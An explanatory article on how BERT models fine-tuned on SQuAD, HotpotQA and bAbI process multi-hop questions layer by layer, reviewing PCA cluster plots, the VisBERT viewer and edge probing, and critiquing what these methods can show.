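# How BERT models fine-tuned for question answering process multi-hop questions, layer by layer

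## BERT, the three datasets and what a hop is

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network that turns text into vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced it in *BERT* (2018) and trained it on English Wikipedia and a large collection of books. Others can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on one task. In question answering, the model receives a question and a text, called the context, and has to find the answer in that text. Some questions can be answered from a single sentence of the context, but a multi-hop question requires several facts, none of which gives the answer alone. For example, to find out when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, a reader must first work out that this is Thom Yorke and then look for his date of birth.

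BERT returns only an answer, after one pass through 12 or 24 layers, so finding out how it reached that answer requires looking at the vectors between the layers. In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, Van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019) examined these vectors in models fine-tuned on the SQuAD, HotpotQA and bAbI datasets. They interpreted the vectors as showing four phases, which they likened to the steps of a human reader. A correct answer is weak evidence that a model followed such steps, since later studies found that a model can answer many supposedly multi-hop questions without combining any facts.

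BERT is old by the standards of 2026. Its original versions have at most 340 million parameters, and it extracts answers from a text, whereas current systems write their own. It is still a useful test case because its weights are public, fine-tuning it on SQuAD takes about half an hour on one of Google's Cloud TPUs, and its answer comes from one known place in the network.

### From question to answer in one pass

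BERT takes the question and context as a single sequence, made up of a classification token, the question, a separator token and the context, in that order. For each token, the model adds up three learned vectors: one for the token itself (from a vocabulary of 30,000), one for its position in the sequence, and one that marks it as part of the question or the context. BERT-base has 12 layers and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers, while BERT-large has 24 layers and uses vectors of 1,024 numbers. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector that layer outputs for it.

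Each layer updates the hidden states in two steps. The first is self-attention, which runs in parallel heads, 12 per layer in BERT-base and 16 in BERT-large. Each head computes three smaller vectors from every hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, after scaling and a softmax, determines how much the second token's value contributes to the first token's update. Any token can use information from any other, whether in the question or the context. In the second step, a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Information therefore moves between sentences only through attention, so combining their facts has to start there.

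BERT's attention runs in both directions, to earlier and to later tokens, and pre-training makes use of this. The trainers picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and had the network predict the originals from the words on both sides. BERT also learned to tell whether one stretch of text really followed another. Devlin and colleagues tested the value of the two directions on SQuAD with a pair of models that had both skipped this next-sentence task. The bidirectional one scored 87.9 F1, and one in which a token could draw only on the tokens to its left scored 77.8. (F1 measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the reference answer; exact match, the stricter measure, accepts only the same string.)

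On top of the last layer sits the span head, which has to mark where the answer begins and ends. It is tiny. Fine-tuning adds one vector *w* for the start of the answer and another, *v*, for the end. If *h_i* is the last hidden state of token *i*, the probability that the answer starts there is

p_i = exp(w·h_i) / Σ_j exp(w·h_j),

where *j* runs over the tokens of the context. The end has the same formula with *v* in place of *w*. A candidate answer from token *i* to token *j* scores w·h_i + v·h_j, and the model returns the best-scoring span in which the end does not come before the start. Training raises the log-probabilities of the correct start and end, and it adjusts every weight in BERT along the way, not only the two new vectors.

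The head scores each token separately with a dot product, so it cannot compare two sentences or look anything up. BERT's layers must do all the comparing and combining, and the result must be in the hidden states of the answer's tokens by the last layer. A layer-by-layer analysis can therefore work backwards from those hidden states.

The usual set-up for bAbI instead uses a classification head, which takes only the last hidden state of the classification token at the front of the sequence, multiplies it by a matrix with one row per possible answer, and turns the results into probabilities. It can return "yes" or "two" even when the context does not contain the word. Van Aken and colleagues trained bAbI models with both heads, and for the span version they appended all the possible answers to the end of the context. The choice of head affects what we can learn from the hidden states, because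 a span head forces the answer token to be separate from the others in the last layer and a classification head does not.

### SQuAD, HotpotQA and bAbI

SQuAD is the simplest of the three datasets. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers write questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight the answers, which produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. In version 1.1, which the layer-wise studies use, every question has an answer, and the answer is a stretch of words in one given paragraph. When Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 192 questions by hand, they found that most of the difficulty came from wording. The question's syntax differed from the answer sentence's in 64.1% of cases, and a synonym replaced the original word in 33.3% (a question could count under several types). Only 13.6% needed more than one sentence, and that share includes cases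 where a pronoun merely refers to an earlier sentence. SQuAD is therefore useful for studying how BERT matches a question to a passage, but of little use for studying how it chains facts.

HotpotQA was designed to test chaining. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) took pairs of Wikipedia articles in which the opening paragraph of one links to the other, showed crowdworkers both opening paragraphs, and asked for a question that needs the two together. They call the entity that joins the paragraphs the bridge entity, and their example is Thom Yorke in the question about Radiohead. A smaller group of questions asks for a comparison instead, such as which of two basketball players has played for more teams. The workers also marked the sentences that determine the answer, called supporting facts. These give researchers a human record of which sentences should matter, which SQuAD lacks.

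In the version of the task used with BERT here, the two original paragraphs are shuffled with eight others, called distractors. Yang and colleagues retrieved the distractors by searching Wikipedia with the question as the query, so they share words with the question and are hard to rule out quickly. Not all of the 112,779 questions require a chain of reasoning. In a hand-sorted sample of 100 from the development and test sets, 42% required the reader to find a bridge entity and then answer a second question about it. Another 27% were comparisons, and 15% asked for the one entity with two stated properties, which a reader can find by checking candidates against both. Another 6% needed only one paragraph. Yang and colleagues also made the development and test sets harder by excluding questions that their baseline model answered with confidence.

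Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, built bAbI at Facebook to test one skill at a time. Its 20 tasks include counting, negation, path finding and deduction. A simulation of a small world, where people walk between rooms and pick things up, generates the sentences. Most answers are a single word, and each question comes with a list of the relevant statements. The vocabulary is tiny, at 150 words according to Weston and colleagues or 230 according to van Aken and colleagues. This makes for clean experiments, but a network can also succeed by learning the simulator's sentence patterns. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025), which still uses bAbI, also names the limited vocabulary as a possible obstacle to generalisation. HotpotQA is still in use too, and *KGCaRe* (2026) tests question-answering systems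 on 500 of its development questions.

### What counts as a hop

*A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) points out that *hop* means a step between documents for some datasets and a step between sections of one document for others. The survey's own definition covers any collection of pieces of text, which may be sentences, paragraphs or whole documents. A question is multi-hop if the collection contains a set of pieces {p_1, …, p_k}, with k greater than 1, that together entail the answer. A reasoning chain is such a set arranged so that each piece leads to the next and the last leads to the answer. Each step in the chain is a hop.

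Read literally, the definition's condition k > 1 includes any question that a single sentence can answer, because a set of premises that entails an answer still entails it after someone adds an irrelevant sentence. Mavi and colleagues' advice to dataset builders makes clear that they intend no single piece of text to be enough, though a builder can easily miss one that is. In their example, the question is who was president of the United States in the year the Second World War began. The intended chain has two sentences, one giving the year and one giving the president for that year, but another sentence in the collection may say who was president when the war began.

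A hop is one step from a fact to the next, where each fact is a sentence. A supporting fact is a sentence labeled in the dataset as necessary for the answer, and a distractor is a sentence or paragraph that isn't necessary. The bridge entity is the intermediate answer that isn't stated in the question.

Van Aken and colleagues illustrate their analysis with an example from bAbI's task 15, basic deduction, that has all of these in eight short sentences. In the context, wolves are afraid of cats, sheep of wolves, mice of sheep, and cats of sheep. Emily and Winona are wolves, and Gertrude and Jessica are mice. The question is "What is Emily afraid of?" and the answer is cats.

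The solution takes two hops. *Emily is a wolf* leads from Emily to wolf, and *Wolves are afraid of cats* leads from wolf to cats. Those two sentences are the supporting facts, wolf is the bridge entity, and the other six sentences are distractors. Matching words between the question and the context is not enough to find the answer. Only one sentence shares the name Emily with the question, and it does not contain the answer. Four sentences share the words "afraid of", and the feared animals in them are cats, wolves and sheep. A model that only picked one of these three at random would be right a third of the time, so a single correct answer is weak evidence that it followed both hops. The same context also allows a comparison, because replacing Emily with Gertrude in the question changes the right answer to sheep.

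BERT's architecture allows it to solve this question one step at a time but doesn't require it to. In one layer, the hidden state of *Emily* in the question could take in *wolf* from the sentence about her. In a later layer, the hidden state of *cats* could take in both its neighbour *Wolves* and the updated state of *Emily*, and the match between them would raise the score of *cats* as the answer. The sentence about wolves and cats comes first in the context and the one about Emily comes sixth, which is no obstacle because attention runs both ways. But attention could also bring together Emily, wolves and fear in a single layer, or the network could choose *cats* using some regularity of the simulator that doesn't involve wolves. The supporting facts record how a person would justify the answer, but only evidence from inside the network can establish the inference path, the sequence of internal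 steps that actually produces the answer.

### The models that van Aken and colleagues analysed

The analysis uses BERT-base for SQuAD and bAbI, and BERT-large for HotpotQA. Van Aken and colleagues fine-tuned each model for five epochs, tested it on the development set every 1,000 steps and kept the best version. They give the vector size of BERT-base as 512, but Devlin and colleagues give 768; 512 is the maximum number of tokens BERT accepts. The same team later turned the method into a viewer for hidden states, which *VisBERT* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2020) describes.

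HotpotQA contexts average 900 words, which is too long for BERT's limit of 512 tokens. Van Aken and colleagues cut the distracting material by a factor of 2.7 to make the contexts fit. They also dropped the yes/no questions, 7% of the total, because a span head cannot answer them. A second version of the task kept only the supporting sentences, which makes the questions easier and leaves fewer token vectors to tell apart in a plot.

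| Task | Model | Context | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | BERT-base | one paragraph | 87.9 |
| HotpotQA, with distractors | BERT-large | supporting facts and a reduced set of distractors | 56.8 |
| HotpotQA, support only | BERT-large | supporting facts alone | 80.4 |
| bAbI | BERT-base | a short generated story | 93.4 |

Van Aken and colleagues do not name their metric. On SQuAD it is very probably F1, since Devlin and colleagues report 88.5 F1 and 80.8 exact match for BERT-base. When one model was trained on all 20 bAbI tasks together, most of its errors came from the tasks on relative position and path finding, so deductions like Emily's were not the main difficulty.

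Van Aken and colleagues list a baseline of 66.0 beside both of BERT's HotpotQA scores, 80.4 with only the supporting facts and 56.8 with distractors, and credit it to the HotpotQA paper. In that paper, the baseline of Yang and colleagues, an older recurrent network, scores 58.28 F1 on the development set with all eight distractor paragraphs, 63.58 with only the two original paragraphs, and 66.98 with only the supporting facts. None of these matches 66.0, but the support-only score is closest. If the 66.0 is comparable to either BERT score, it is therefore the 80.4, and BERT wins clearly. With distractors, the fair comparison is 56.8 against about 58, which is roughly a tie rather than the nine-point deficit implied by 66.0, although BERT had the easier task because it was given fewer distractors.

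The gap between BERT's own two scores is more informative. BERT scores 80.4 when given only the supporting facts and 56.8 when distractors are added. The longer input may account for part of the 23.6-point difference, and the two scores come from separately fine-tuned models. Still, BERT answers most of these questions when it is given only the right sentences, so much of its trouble with HotpotQA seems to be in finding them.

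## Clusters of token vectors from layer to layer

If much of BERT's trouble with HotpotQA lies in finding the right sentences, its hidden states may show which layers find them. Van Aken and colleagues plotted the hidden states for one question at a time, layer by layer, and noted which tokens lay close together. They chose hidden states over attention weights because other researchers had questioned whether attention weights explain a model's output. They based their four phases on these plots and supported them with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the hidden states.

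### From hidden states to a plot

Van Aken and colleagues randomly picked questions from each test set, some that the model had answered correctly and some that it hadn't. For each question, they saved the hidden state of every token after every layer, excluding padding. A SQuAD input of 200 tokens gives 12 sets of 200 vectors, each with 768 numbers. Positions in this vector space have no known meaning, and each layer can rearrange the space freely, so they took closeness between two tokens as a sign that the network relates them.

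To make the sets visible they reduced each one to two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA). Let *h_1*, …, *h_n* be the hidden states of the *n* tokens at one layer, and *m* their mean. PCA finds the direction *u_1* along which the vectors h_i − m vary most, and then the direction *u_2*, at right angles to *u_1*, with the most remaining variance. Token *i* appears in the plot at

(u_1·(h_i − m), u_2·(h_i − m)).

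Van Aken and Löser explain that VisBERT, the team's viewer for hidden states, computes *u_1* and *u_2* separately for each question and layer. The axes are therefore not comparable from one plot to the next. A token that jumps from left to right between two layers may have kept its place among the other tokens, so only the grouping within a layer is informative.

A projection like this can shorten distances but never lengthen them. Tokens that are far apart in the plot are therefore at least that far apart in the full space, but tokens that look close may be far apart along the 766 directions that the plot omits. The share of the variance that the plot keeps depends on the question and the layer, and Van Aken and colleagues do not report it. If the two components hold 30% of the variance, the plot keeps 30% of the average squared distance between tokens. The plots are thus better evidence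 that tokens are separate than that they belong together, though most of the four phases are about tokens that belong together.

They checked the clusters in the full space using k-means, which starts with *k* centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until nothing changes. The resulting clusters matched the ones in the plots. This match gives only limited support, because they set *k* to the number of clusters they had seen in the plot, and k-means returns *k* groups even when the data form one even cloud. K-means also works with squared distances, as PCA does, so a direction with very large variance will shape both results. They had also tried reducing the dimensions with t-SNE and independent component analysis, and kept PCA because its clusters were the most distinct. Choosing a method this way is sensible for getting a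 readable plot, but it favours plots that look more clustered than the data are.

### The four phases on two questions

Van Aken and colleagues illustrate the phases with one question from SQuAD and one from bAbI. The SQuAD question is "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?" The first sentence of its context lists the UK and Ireland among several countries whose schools commonly punish pupils with detention. The bAbI question is the one about Emily, whose supporting facts are *Emily is a wolf* and *Wolves are afraid of cats*.

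In the early layers, tokens group by topic. At the second layer of the SQuAD model, one cluster holds words about school and another holds words about countries. The bAbI model also groups related words at its second layer. Van Aken and colleagues compare this to Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. The result is unsurprising, because BERT's input already contains a learned vector for each token, and only two layers have processed it by this point.

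In the middle layers, the researchers see entities cluster with their mentions and attributes. In the detention example, one cluster contains *detention*, *schools*, *countries* and the names of countries where schools use detention. In the bAbI example, *Emily* is grouped with *wolf* and its plural, *Wolves*. They interpret this as the network recognising Emily as relevant and linking her to wolf, which would be the first hop. They report similar clusters for HotpotQA, with more cases in which different words refer to the same entity.

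A simpler possible explanation is that both clusters come from sentence membership and similarity of meaning, without any step in which the network works out what Emily is. In another of their plots, the tokens of a SQuAD example at layer 7 cluster by sentence. They attribute this to the position vectors, which BERT adds once, before the first layer, and which still seem to have an effect deep in the network. Every word they list from the detention cluster occurs in the opening sentence of the context. *Emily* and *wolf* appear together in a four-word sentence, and *Wolves* is the plural of *wolf*. Winona, also a wolf in the story, would be a useful comparison. If *Winona* lies as close to *wolf* as *Emily* does, the cluster reflects the facts of the story and has nothing to do with the question.

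Later, the question tokens move to the same area as the supporting facts. VisBERT places this in the third quarter of the layers, although it happens earlier for some questions. In the detention example, the question tokens move close to the sentence about common punishments, which shares the words *common*, *UK* and *Ireland* with the question. In the Emily example, they move close to *Wolves are afraid of cats*, even though shared words cannot identify the right sentence.

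The question does not join *Emily is a wolf*, which is just as necessary for the answer. Van Aken and colleagues note that the question matches only the subset of supporting facts that decides the answer. Their account can accommodate this if the middle layers have already passed *wolf* to the *Emily* in the question, because the only sentence still needed is then the one about what wolves fear. But in that case the plot of question and facts shows only one of the two hops, and the evidence for the other is the cluster of *Emily*, *wolf* and *Wolves*, which has the simpler explanation above. Van Aken and Löser write that multi-hop questions show a cluster for each hop, but the example they print to illustrate the viewer is a SQuAD question, so it isn't evidence for this claim.

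Position could also explain which sentence the question joins. In both examples, the question joins the first sentence of the context, which directly follows it in BERT's input, while *Emily is a wolf* comes much later. If position still shapes the clusters at these depths, as the plot of sentence membership suggests, the question might have joined the first sentence regardless of its content. But BERT's input also marks question and context with different vectors, which makes this less likely. Moving *Wolves are afraid of cats* to the end of the story would show whether position is the reason in this example. So would asking about Gertrude, the mouse, because the question should then join *Mice are afraid of sheep* if content determines the match.

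In the last layers, the earlier clusters break up. The answer (*detention* in one example and *cats* in the other) separates from the rest of the tokens, sometimes along with a few other candidate answers, and the remaining tokens merge into one or more uniform groups.

Van Aken and colleagues compare this sequence to human reasoning, in which people first apply knowledge of the language, then relate parts of the text to each other, then select what is important. They add that the order may differ in BERT, and that BERT can run several phases at once because it has access to the whole input. They describe the patterns as recurring and their two examples as representative, and they put HotpotQA examples in a supplement because of their length. They do not say how many questions they plotted or how many went through all four phases, so a reader cannot tell how common the full sequence is among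 multi-hop questions.

### Uncertain answers and the VisBERT viewer

The phases do not appear for every question, and their presence is more closely tied to the model's confidence than to whether its answer is correct. When the model has little confidence in its answer, which often happens when the answer is far from the correct one, most tokens stay in a single cluster from layer to layer. In other cases, the topical clusters of the early layers persist to the end. When the model is confident and wrong, the phases look much as they do for a correct answer but centre on the wrong one. Van Aken and colleagues trace one such error to a wrong supporting fact.

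VisBERT lets users look for such patterns in a browser, using the three models fine-tuned for SQuAD, HotpotQA and bAbI. The user picks a test question or types in a new one with its context, and VisBERT shows the predicted answer and a plot with one dot per token. Colours distinguish the question, the supporting facts, the rest of the context and the predicted answer. The user can hide any of these groups and move through the layers with a slider. In the printed example, from layer 10 of the SQuAD model, irrelevant context is on the left, the question and the supporting fact are together in the middle, and the predicted answer is on the right.

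Two features of VisBERT call for caution. The viewer displays an estimate of the layer's phase next to the slider, so users know what to expect before they look. When a user types in a new question with its correct answer, VisBERT marks only the sentence containing the answer as a supporting fact. In a two-hop question, the other supporting fact then has the same colour as irrelevant context, which hides a fact the user would want to follow.

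The option to type in new text is still the most valuable part of the tool. Van Aken and Löser suggest adding distracting sentences to a context and checking whether the model still follows the same path. A user can also reorder sentences or swap names to test whether a pattern seen in one plot persists when the text changes.

### The same plots for GPT-2

Van Aken and colleagues also tried the method on the small version of GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter model from OpenAI. Like BERT, GPT-2 is a Transformer, but its tokens can draw only on earlier tokens, not later ones. In every layer except the embedding layer, the first block and the last block, the plots showed two clusters, one containing only the first token of the input. The researchers left this token out and fitted PCA to the rest.

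In GPT-2's last layer, the token vectors of the question about Emily and its supporting fact are separate from those of most of the story, as are those of a distractor, *Sheep are afraid of wolves*. The answer, *cats*, stays with the rest of its sentence. Van Aken and colleagues conclude from the resemblance to BERT that their findings hold for other Transformers too.

GPT-2's one-way attention makes this hard to accept. Van Aken and colleagues mention that the first token is often the question word, so the question seems to have come before the story, which begins with *Wolves are afraid of cats*. The hidden states of that sentence can therefore depend only on the question and the sentence itself, and would be the same if the sixth sentence made Emily a mouse. GPT-2 cannot have worked out at that point that Emily is a wolf, so something else must set the sentence apart in the plot. Van Aken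 and colleagues explain the stray distractor by its similar meaning, but it is also the second sentence of the story, so the two sentences that stand apart are the two closest to the question. The resemblance between the models may come from word order and shared vocabulary rather than a common line of reasoning.

The same limit explains why *cats* stays where it is, since at that point in the text GPT-2 has no information that would mark it as the answer. Yet GPT-2 scored 99.9 on bAbI, against 93.4 for BERT, so it must combine the facts at a later token, perhaps at the end of the input or in the list of possible answers that van Aken and colleagues appended for their span models. A network can therefore solve bAbI almost perfectly without the answer word in the story ever separating from its neighbours.

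### Why BERT's answer has to stand apart

For BERT with a span head, the separation of the answer in the last layer follows largely from the way the head works. The head gives each token a score w·h_i, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If *a* is the correct start token and *j* any other token of the context, then

p_a / p_j = exp(w·(h_a − h_j)).

The odds between two tokens depend only on how far apart their hidden states lie along *w*. If the answer's logit is 5 higher, its odds are e⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1, over that one rival. A longer context requires a larger lead. If 299 other tokens all trail by the same amount, the answer needs a lead of about 7.9 to reach a probability of 90%. So whenever the model is confident and correct, the answer's hidden state must lie well beyond the others along *w*, regardless of how the model found the answer.

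Training creates this gap. The loss for the start of the answer is −log p_a. Its gradient with respect to *h_a* is −(1 − p_a)w, and with respect to the hidden state of another token *j* it is p_j w. Gradient descent therefore tends to change the network so that the answer's hidden state moves along *w* and every other token's moves the opposite way. The same holds for the end of the answer. The loss has this effect whether a model picks its answer by matching words or by chaining two facts, so answer extraction cannot help to tell the two apart.

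The formula does not guarantee that the gap will be visible, because PCA selects directions by their variance, without using *w*. If one token lies a distance *d* from *n* − 1 others that share a single point, it adds only about d²/n to the variance in that direction, which may be too little for the direction to be among the top two components. When the answer does stand out in the plot, the gap is large compared with the other differences between tokens. A token's direction from the others matters as well as its distance, so Van Aken and Löser's description, in which the model chooses the answer tokens furthest from the rest, needs a correction. Distance at right angles to *w* does not raise a token's score, and a token far out in the direction opposite to *w* can be the least likely answer.

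The formula also roughly explains why the tokens form an undivided cluster in the last layer when a span model is unsure. If no token has a clear lead along *w*, none has to stand apart there. The plots are more informative for earlier layers, which the head doesn't act on directly. The formula doesn't predict an undivided cluster in the middle layers, or an answer that separates several layers before the end.

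### What distance measures in these spaces

The other three phases rest on the assumption that tokens with nearby vectors are related. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) tested how hidden states are arranged in pre-trained BERT, GPT-2 and an older model, ELMo. He used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If hidden states pointed evenly in all directions, the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words would be 0. In almost every layer of all three models, the average was well above 0, which means the vectors lie in a narrow cone. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and close to 1 in the last layer, where the vectors of any two words point in nearly the same direction.

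A raw similarity therefore means little without a baseline. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word whose vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If vectors were spread evenly in all directions, this would show that context hardly changes the word's vector. But if random words average 0.99, the word's own vectors are less alike than those of random words. He corrects for this by subtracting the average for random words in the same layer. PCA avoids part of the problem because it subtracts the mean *m*, which removes the direction all the tokens share. But van Aken and colleagues give no comparable baseline for their distances, such as the usual distance between the question and an unrelated sentence.

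Ethayarajh also found that at every layer of BERT, two words from the same sentence have more similar vectors on average than two random words, though the difference shrinks in the higher layers. His models were not fine-tuned and had no question to answer. Some grouping by sentence is therefore normal for BERT, and a cluster of *Emily* and *wolf* counts as evidence for a hop only if it is tighter than that grouping.

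The dimensions of a token vector also contribute unequally to similarity. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine into the contributions of the 768 dimensions and found that between one and five of them dominate it in the later layers of the models they tested. In layer 11 of BERT, counting from 1, a single dimension supplies 88% of the average similarity between random tokens. After they removed it, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones, so almost entirely different pairs counted as similar. These dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. Timkey and van Schijndel also set single dimensions to zero and measured how far the model's word predictions changed. The dimensions that dominate similarity were not the ones that most affected these predictions, although the mismatch was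 milder in BERT than in GPT-2.

Their work explains why van Aken and colleagues saw GPT-2's first token form a cluster by itself in layers 2 to 11. In those layers, the vectors of any two first-position tokens have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. The cluster was a by-product of the token's position, although it had looked like something GPT-2 does with the question word.

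The BERT plots are less distorted than these cosine figures suggest. PCA and k-means use ordinary straight-line distance, and Timkey and van Schijndel repeated their test with it. They describe the results as similar to those for cosine, which is true of some other models, but the effect in BERT is much weaker. With the most variable dimension removed, the remaining ones still explain 98% of the variance in distance at layer 7 and 99% at layer 12. The figure drops sharply only at layer 11, to 43%. A single dimension is therefore unlikely to account for a BERT plot from the middle or last layer, but it might account for one from layer 11. They tested pre-trained models on Wikipedia text, and fine-tuning for question answering may have changed these results. They recommend subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives all dimensions equal weight. Anyone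 who repeats the BERT plots could check whether the clusters still appear after this step.

Even a direction with large variance may reflect something uninteresting. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) shows PCA plots of BERT's word vectors in which the top two components strongly reflect word frequency. Some of the structure in a two-dimensional plot could therefore be a division between common and rare words.

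### What a simplified view leaves out

The network may also use information that varies too little to appear in the plot. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small two-layer Transformers to predict the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. They then kept only the few directions with the most variance in the second layer's queries and keys, put these simplified vectors back into the network, and compared its predictions with those of the original.

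On bracket patterns from the training data, keeping four directions was enough for the simplified network to agree with the original almost every time. On new patterns, the original still did nearly perfectly, but the simplified network often gave different answers. Replacing each vector with the centre of its k-means cluster produced a similar gap. Friedman and colleagues found that the simplified vectors kept coarse features, such as whether a bracket sits at an odd or even depth, but lost finer distinctions that the original needed for unfamiliar strings. An account of the network based only on the simplified vectors and familiar examples would therefore have been wrong about how it handles new ones.

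Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with four-layer models trained on Java code. The gap was largest when the model had to complete a name that had appeared earlier in the program. Simplifying one attention head cut agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on programming languages the model had not seen. Linking the *Emily* of the question to the *Emily* of the story is a similar task, so it may also depend on features that a two-dimensional plot omits. However, these models were small, and the experiment simplified the queries and keys of a single head at a time rather than projecting the whole hidden state. One could test BERT directly by projecting its hidden states onto the two plotted directions, running the remaining layers and checking whether the answer stays the same. With only 2 of 768 directions kept, the answer would very probably change,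 which would show that the plot leaves out much of what the network uses.

### From plots to measurements

The plots are still useful for finding hypotheses that nobody would otherwise have thought to test, and Van Aken and colleagues call their own analysis of them qualitative. In these plots, BERT appears to link Emily to *wolf* some layers before it links the question to the sentence about wolves. This hypothesis about order is definite enough to be proved false, and it could not have come from BERT's score on bAbI.

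For his master's thesis, *Subjective Question Answering*, Muttenthaler (2020) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a six-layer version of BERT, on SubjQA, a set of questions about opinions in reviews of books, restaurants and other things. He first plotted the token vectors as van Aken and colleagues did, then took measurements for the answer tokens. In the plots for the question "how was the end?", with the answer "The ending was disappointing", the question and the answer had both separated from the rest of the review by layer 4. Across the plots, the answer tokens also seemed to lie closer together when the model was right.

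He then checked this over the whole test set. For each question with a correct answer of more than one token, he reduced the hidden states with PCA, keeping enough components to explain 95% of the variance rather than the two used in a plot, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens in the correct answer. At layer 5, this average exceeded 0.5 for about 64% of the questions the model answered correctly and about 29% of those it got wrong. The difference between right and wrong answers was statistically significant in layers 4, 5 and 6. A second model, fine-tuned and tested on SQuAD, showed the same pattern in layers 5 and 6.

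The impression from the plots was correct on average, but similarity only modestly helps predict whether a single answer is right. If a model answers half its questions correctly, a similarity above 0.5 raises the chance that a given answer is right from 50% to about 69%. Muttenthaler notes that some wrong predictions also come with high similarity. He hopes the measure could flag errors when nobody knows the correct answer, but he computed it on the tokens of the correct answer, which would be unavailable in that case. It would have to use the predicted answer instead, and the tokens of a confident wrong prediction might be clustered just as tightly. The span head probably also contributes to the effect in layer 6, because a correct prediction requires the first and last tokens of the answer to stand out from the context. The difference in layers 4 and 5 is more interesting because the span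 head influences them less directly.

Muttenthaler's measurement concerns the answer, where a model that chains facts and one that takes a shortcut look most alike. The same approach would work for the question and the supporting facts. For every bAbI and HotpotQA question, researchers could record which sentence lies closest to the question at each layer and count how often it is a supporting fact. Shuffling the sentences would control for position, and comparing only sentences that share the same number of words with the question would control for vocabulary. In the Emily story, *Emily is a wolf* should be closest in earlier layers and *Wolves are afraid of cats* in later ones, wherever the two sentences appear. Even a high count would not show whether BERT uses this closeness to reach its answer. Testing that requires changing the hidden states, for example by copying one from a run about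 a different animal, and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

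## What probes read from each layer before and after fine-tuning

Reading a plot means judging by eye which tokens belong together, so Van Aken and colleagues also trained probes, which give each layer a score over a whole test set. The probes recover the categories of names in fairly early layers and the links between names in later ones. BERT gets nearly the same scores before it is fine-tuned for question answering, so most of what the probes detect comes from pre-training. The order in which the categories and links appear would suit a model that first collects facts and then combines them, but the few differences that fine-tuning makes are better evidence about question answering.

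### Edge probing step by step

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) describes the method, called edge probing, as a common format for many language tasks. Annotators mark one or two spans of tokens in a text and give them a label. The probe receives only the hidden states of the tokens inside the spans and predicts the label. In a coreference task, the spans might be *Emily* and *she*, and the label indicates whether both refer to the same person. The word *she* doesn't identify Emily, so a probe that reliably gets such pairs right must rely on information that BERT's layers have carried from the rest of the text into the two hidden states.

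Van Aken and colleagues freeze a fine-tuned model so that training the probe cannot change BERT to suit the task. They run the annotated texts through it and keep the hidden states of one layer. Because spans differ in length, they pool the states of the marked tokens into a vector of fixed size. A two-layer classifier learns to predict the probability of each label from this vector. They train and score a new classifier for each layer, which makes 12 probes per task for BERT-base and 24 for BERT-large. They repeat the process with models that have not been fine-tuned, so every curve has a baseline.

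The score is macro F1. For one label, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision *P* (the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are right) and recall *R* (the share of the true cases it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all labels, giving each label equal weight. Micro F1, which other studies below use, pools all the examples first, so common labels count for more. With 18 labels, a probe that stops recognising one rare label can lose up to 5.6 points of macro F1 while its micro F1 barely changes.

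Three of the tasks come from the original edge-probing collection. In named entity labeling, the probe predicts which of 18 categories a name belongs to, and in coreference, it predicts whether two mentions refer to the same thing. Both use OntoNotes, a large body of annotated text. In relation classification, the probe predicts which of nine directional relations connects two entities in a sentence from the web. Van Aken and colleagues added two more probes, one for supporting facts, which the next section covers, and one for question type. The question-type probe predicts from a whole question what kind of answer it needs, such as a person, a place or a number. They write that the dataset has 500 fine-grained types, but Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, use the same dataset with 50 labels, so 500 is probably a mistake.

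None of these four tasks uses text from SQuAD, HotpotQA or bAbI. The probes therefore measure how a question-answering model processes sentences from other datasets, which matters when their results seem to conflict with those of other studies.

### The curves for entities, coreference, relations and question type

The probes do poorly on all the tasks in the earliest layers. Their scores rise first for entity categories, while scores for coreference and relations rise and peak in later layers. Van Aken and colleagues found this pattern in both BERT-base and BERT-large, and they link it to the second phase in their plots, in which entities cluster with their mentions and attributes.

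Fine-tuning on SQuAD or bAbI barely changed these three curves. Van Aken and colleagues reasonably conclude that pre-training already covers the abilities in question. But the small change also weakens the link to the second phase. If coreference and relation scores rise the same way in an untuned model, the rise cannot show that the fine-tuned model is gathering the facts for a particular question. At most, it shows that the information needed to do so is available by the middle of the network.

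Probe scores for the HotpotQA model stay close to those for untuned BERT-large through most of the 24 layers, then drop below them in the last few. In those last layers, probes for entities and coreference still do well on the untuned model but not on the fine-tuned one. Van Aken and colleagues attribute this to answer selection, which is plausible because the span head's training loss does not reward preserving whether a name belongs to a city or a company. However, they did not probe a BERT-large model trained on SQuAD, so their results cannot separate the effect of HotpotQA from that of the larger network.

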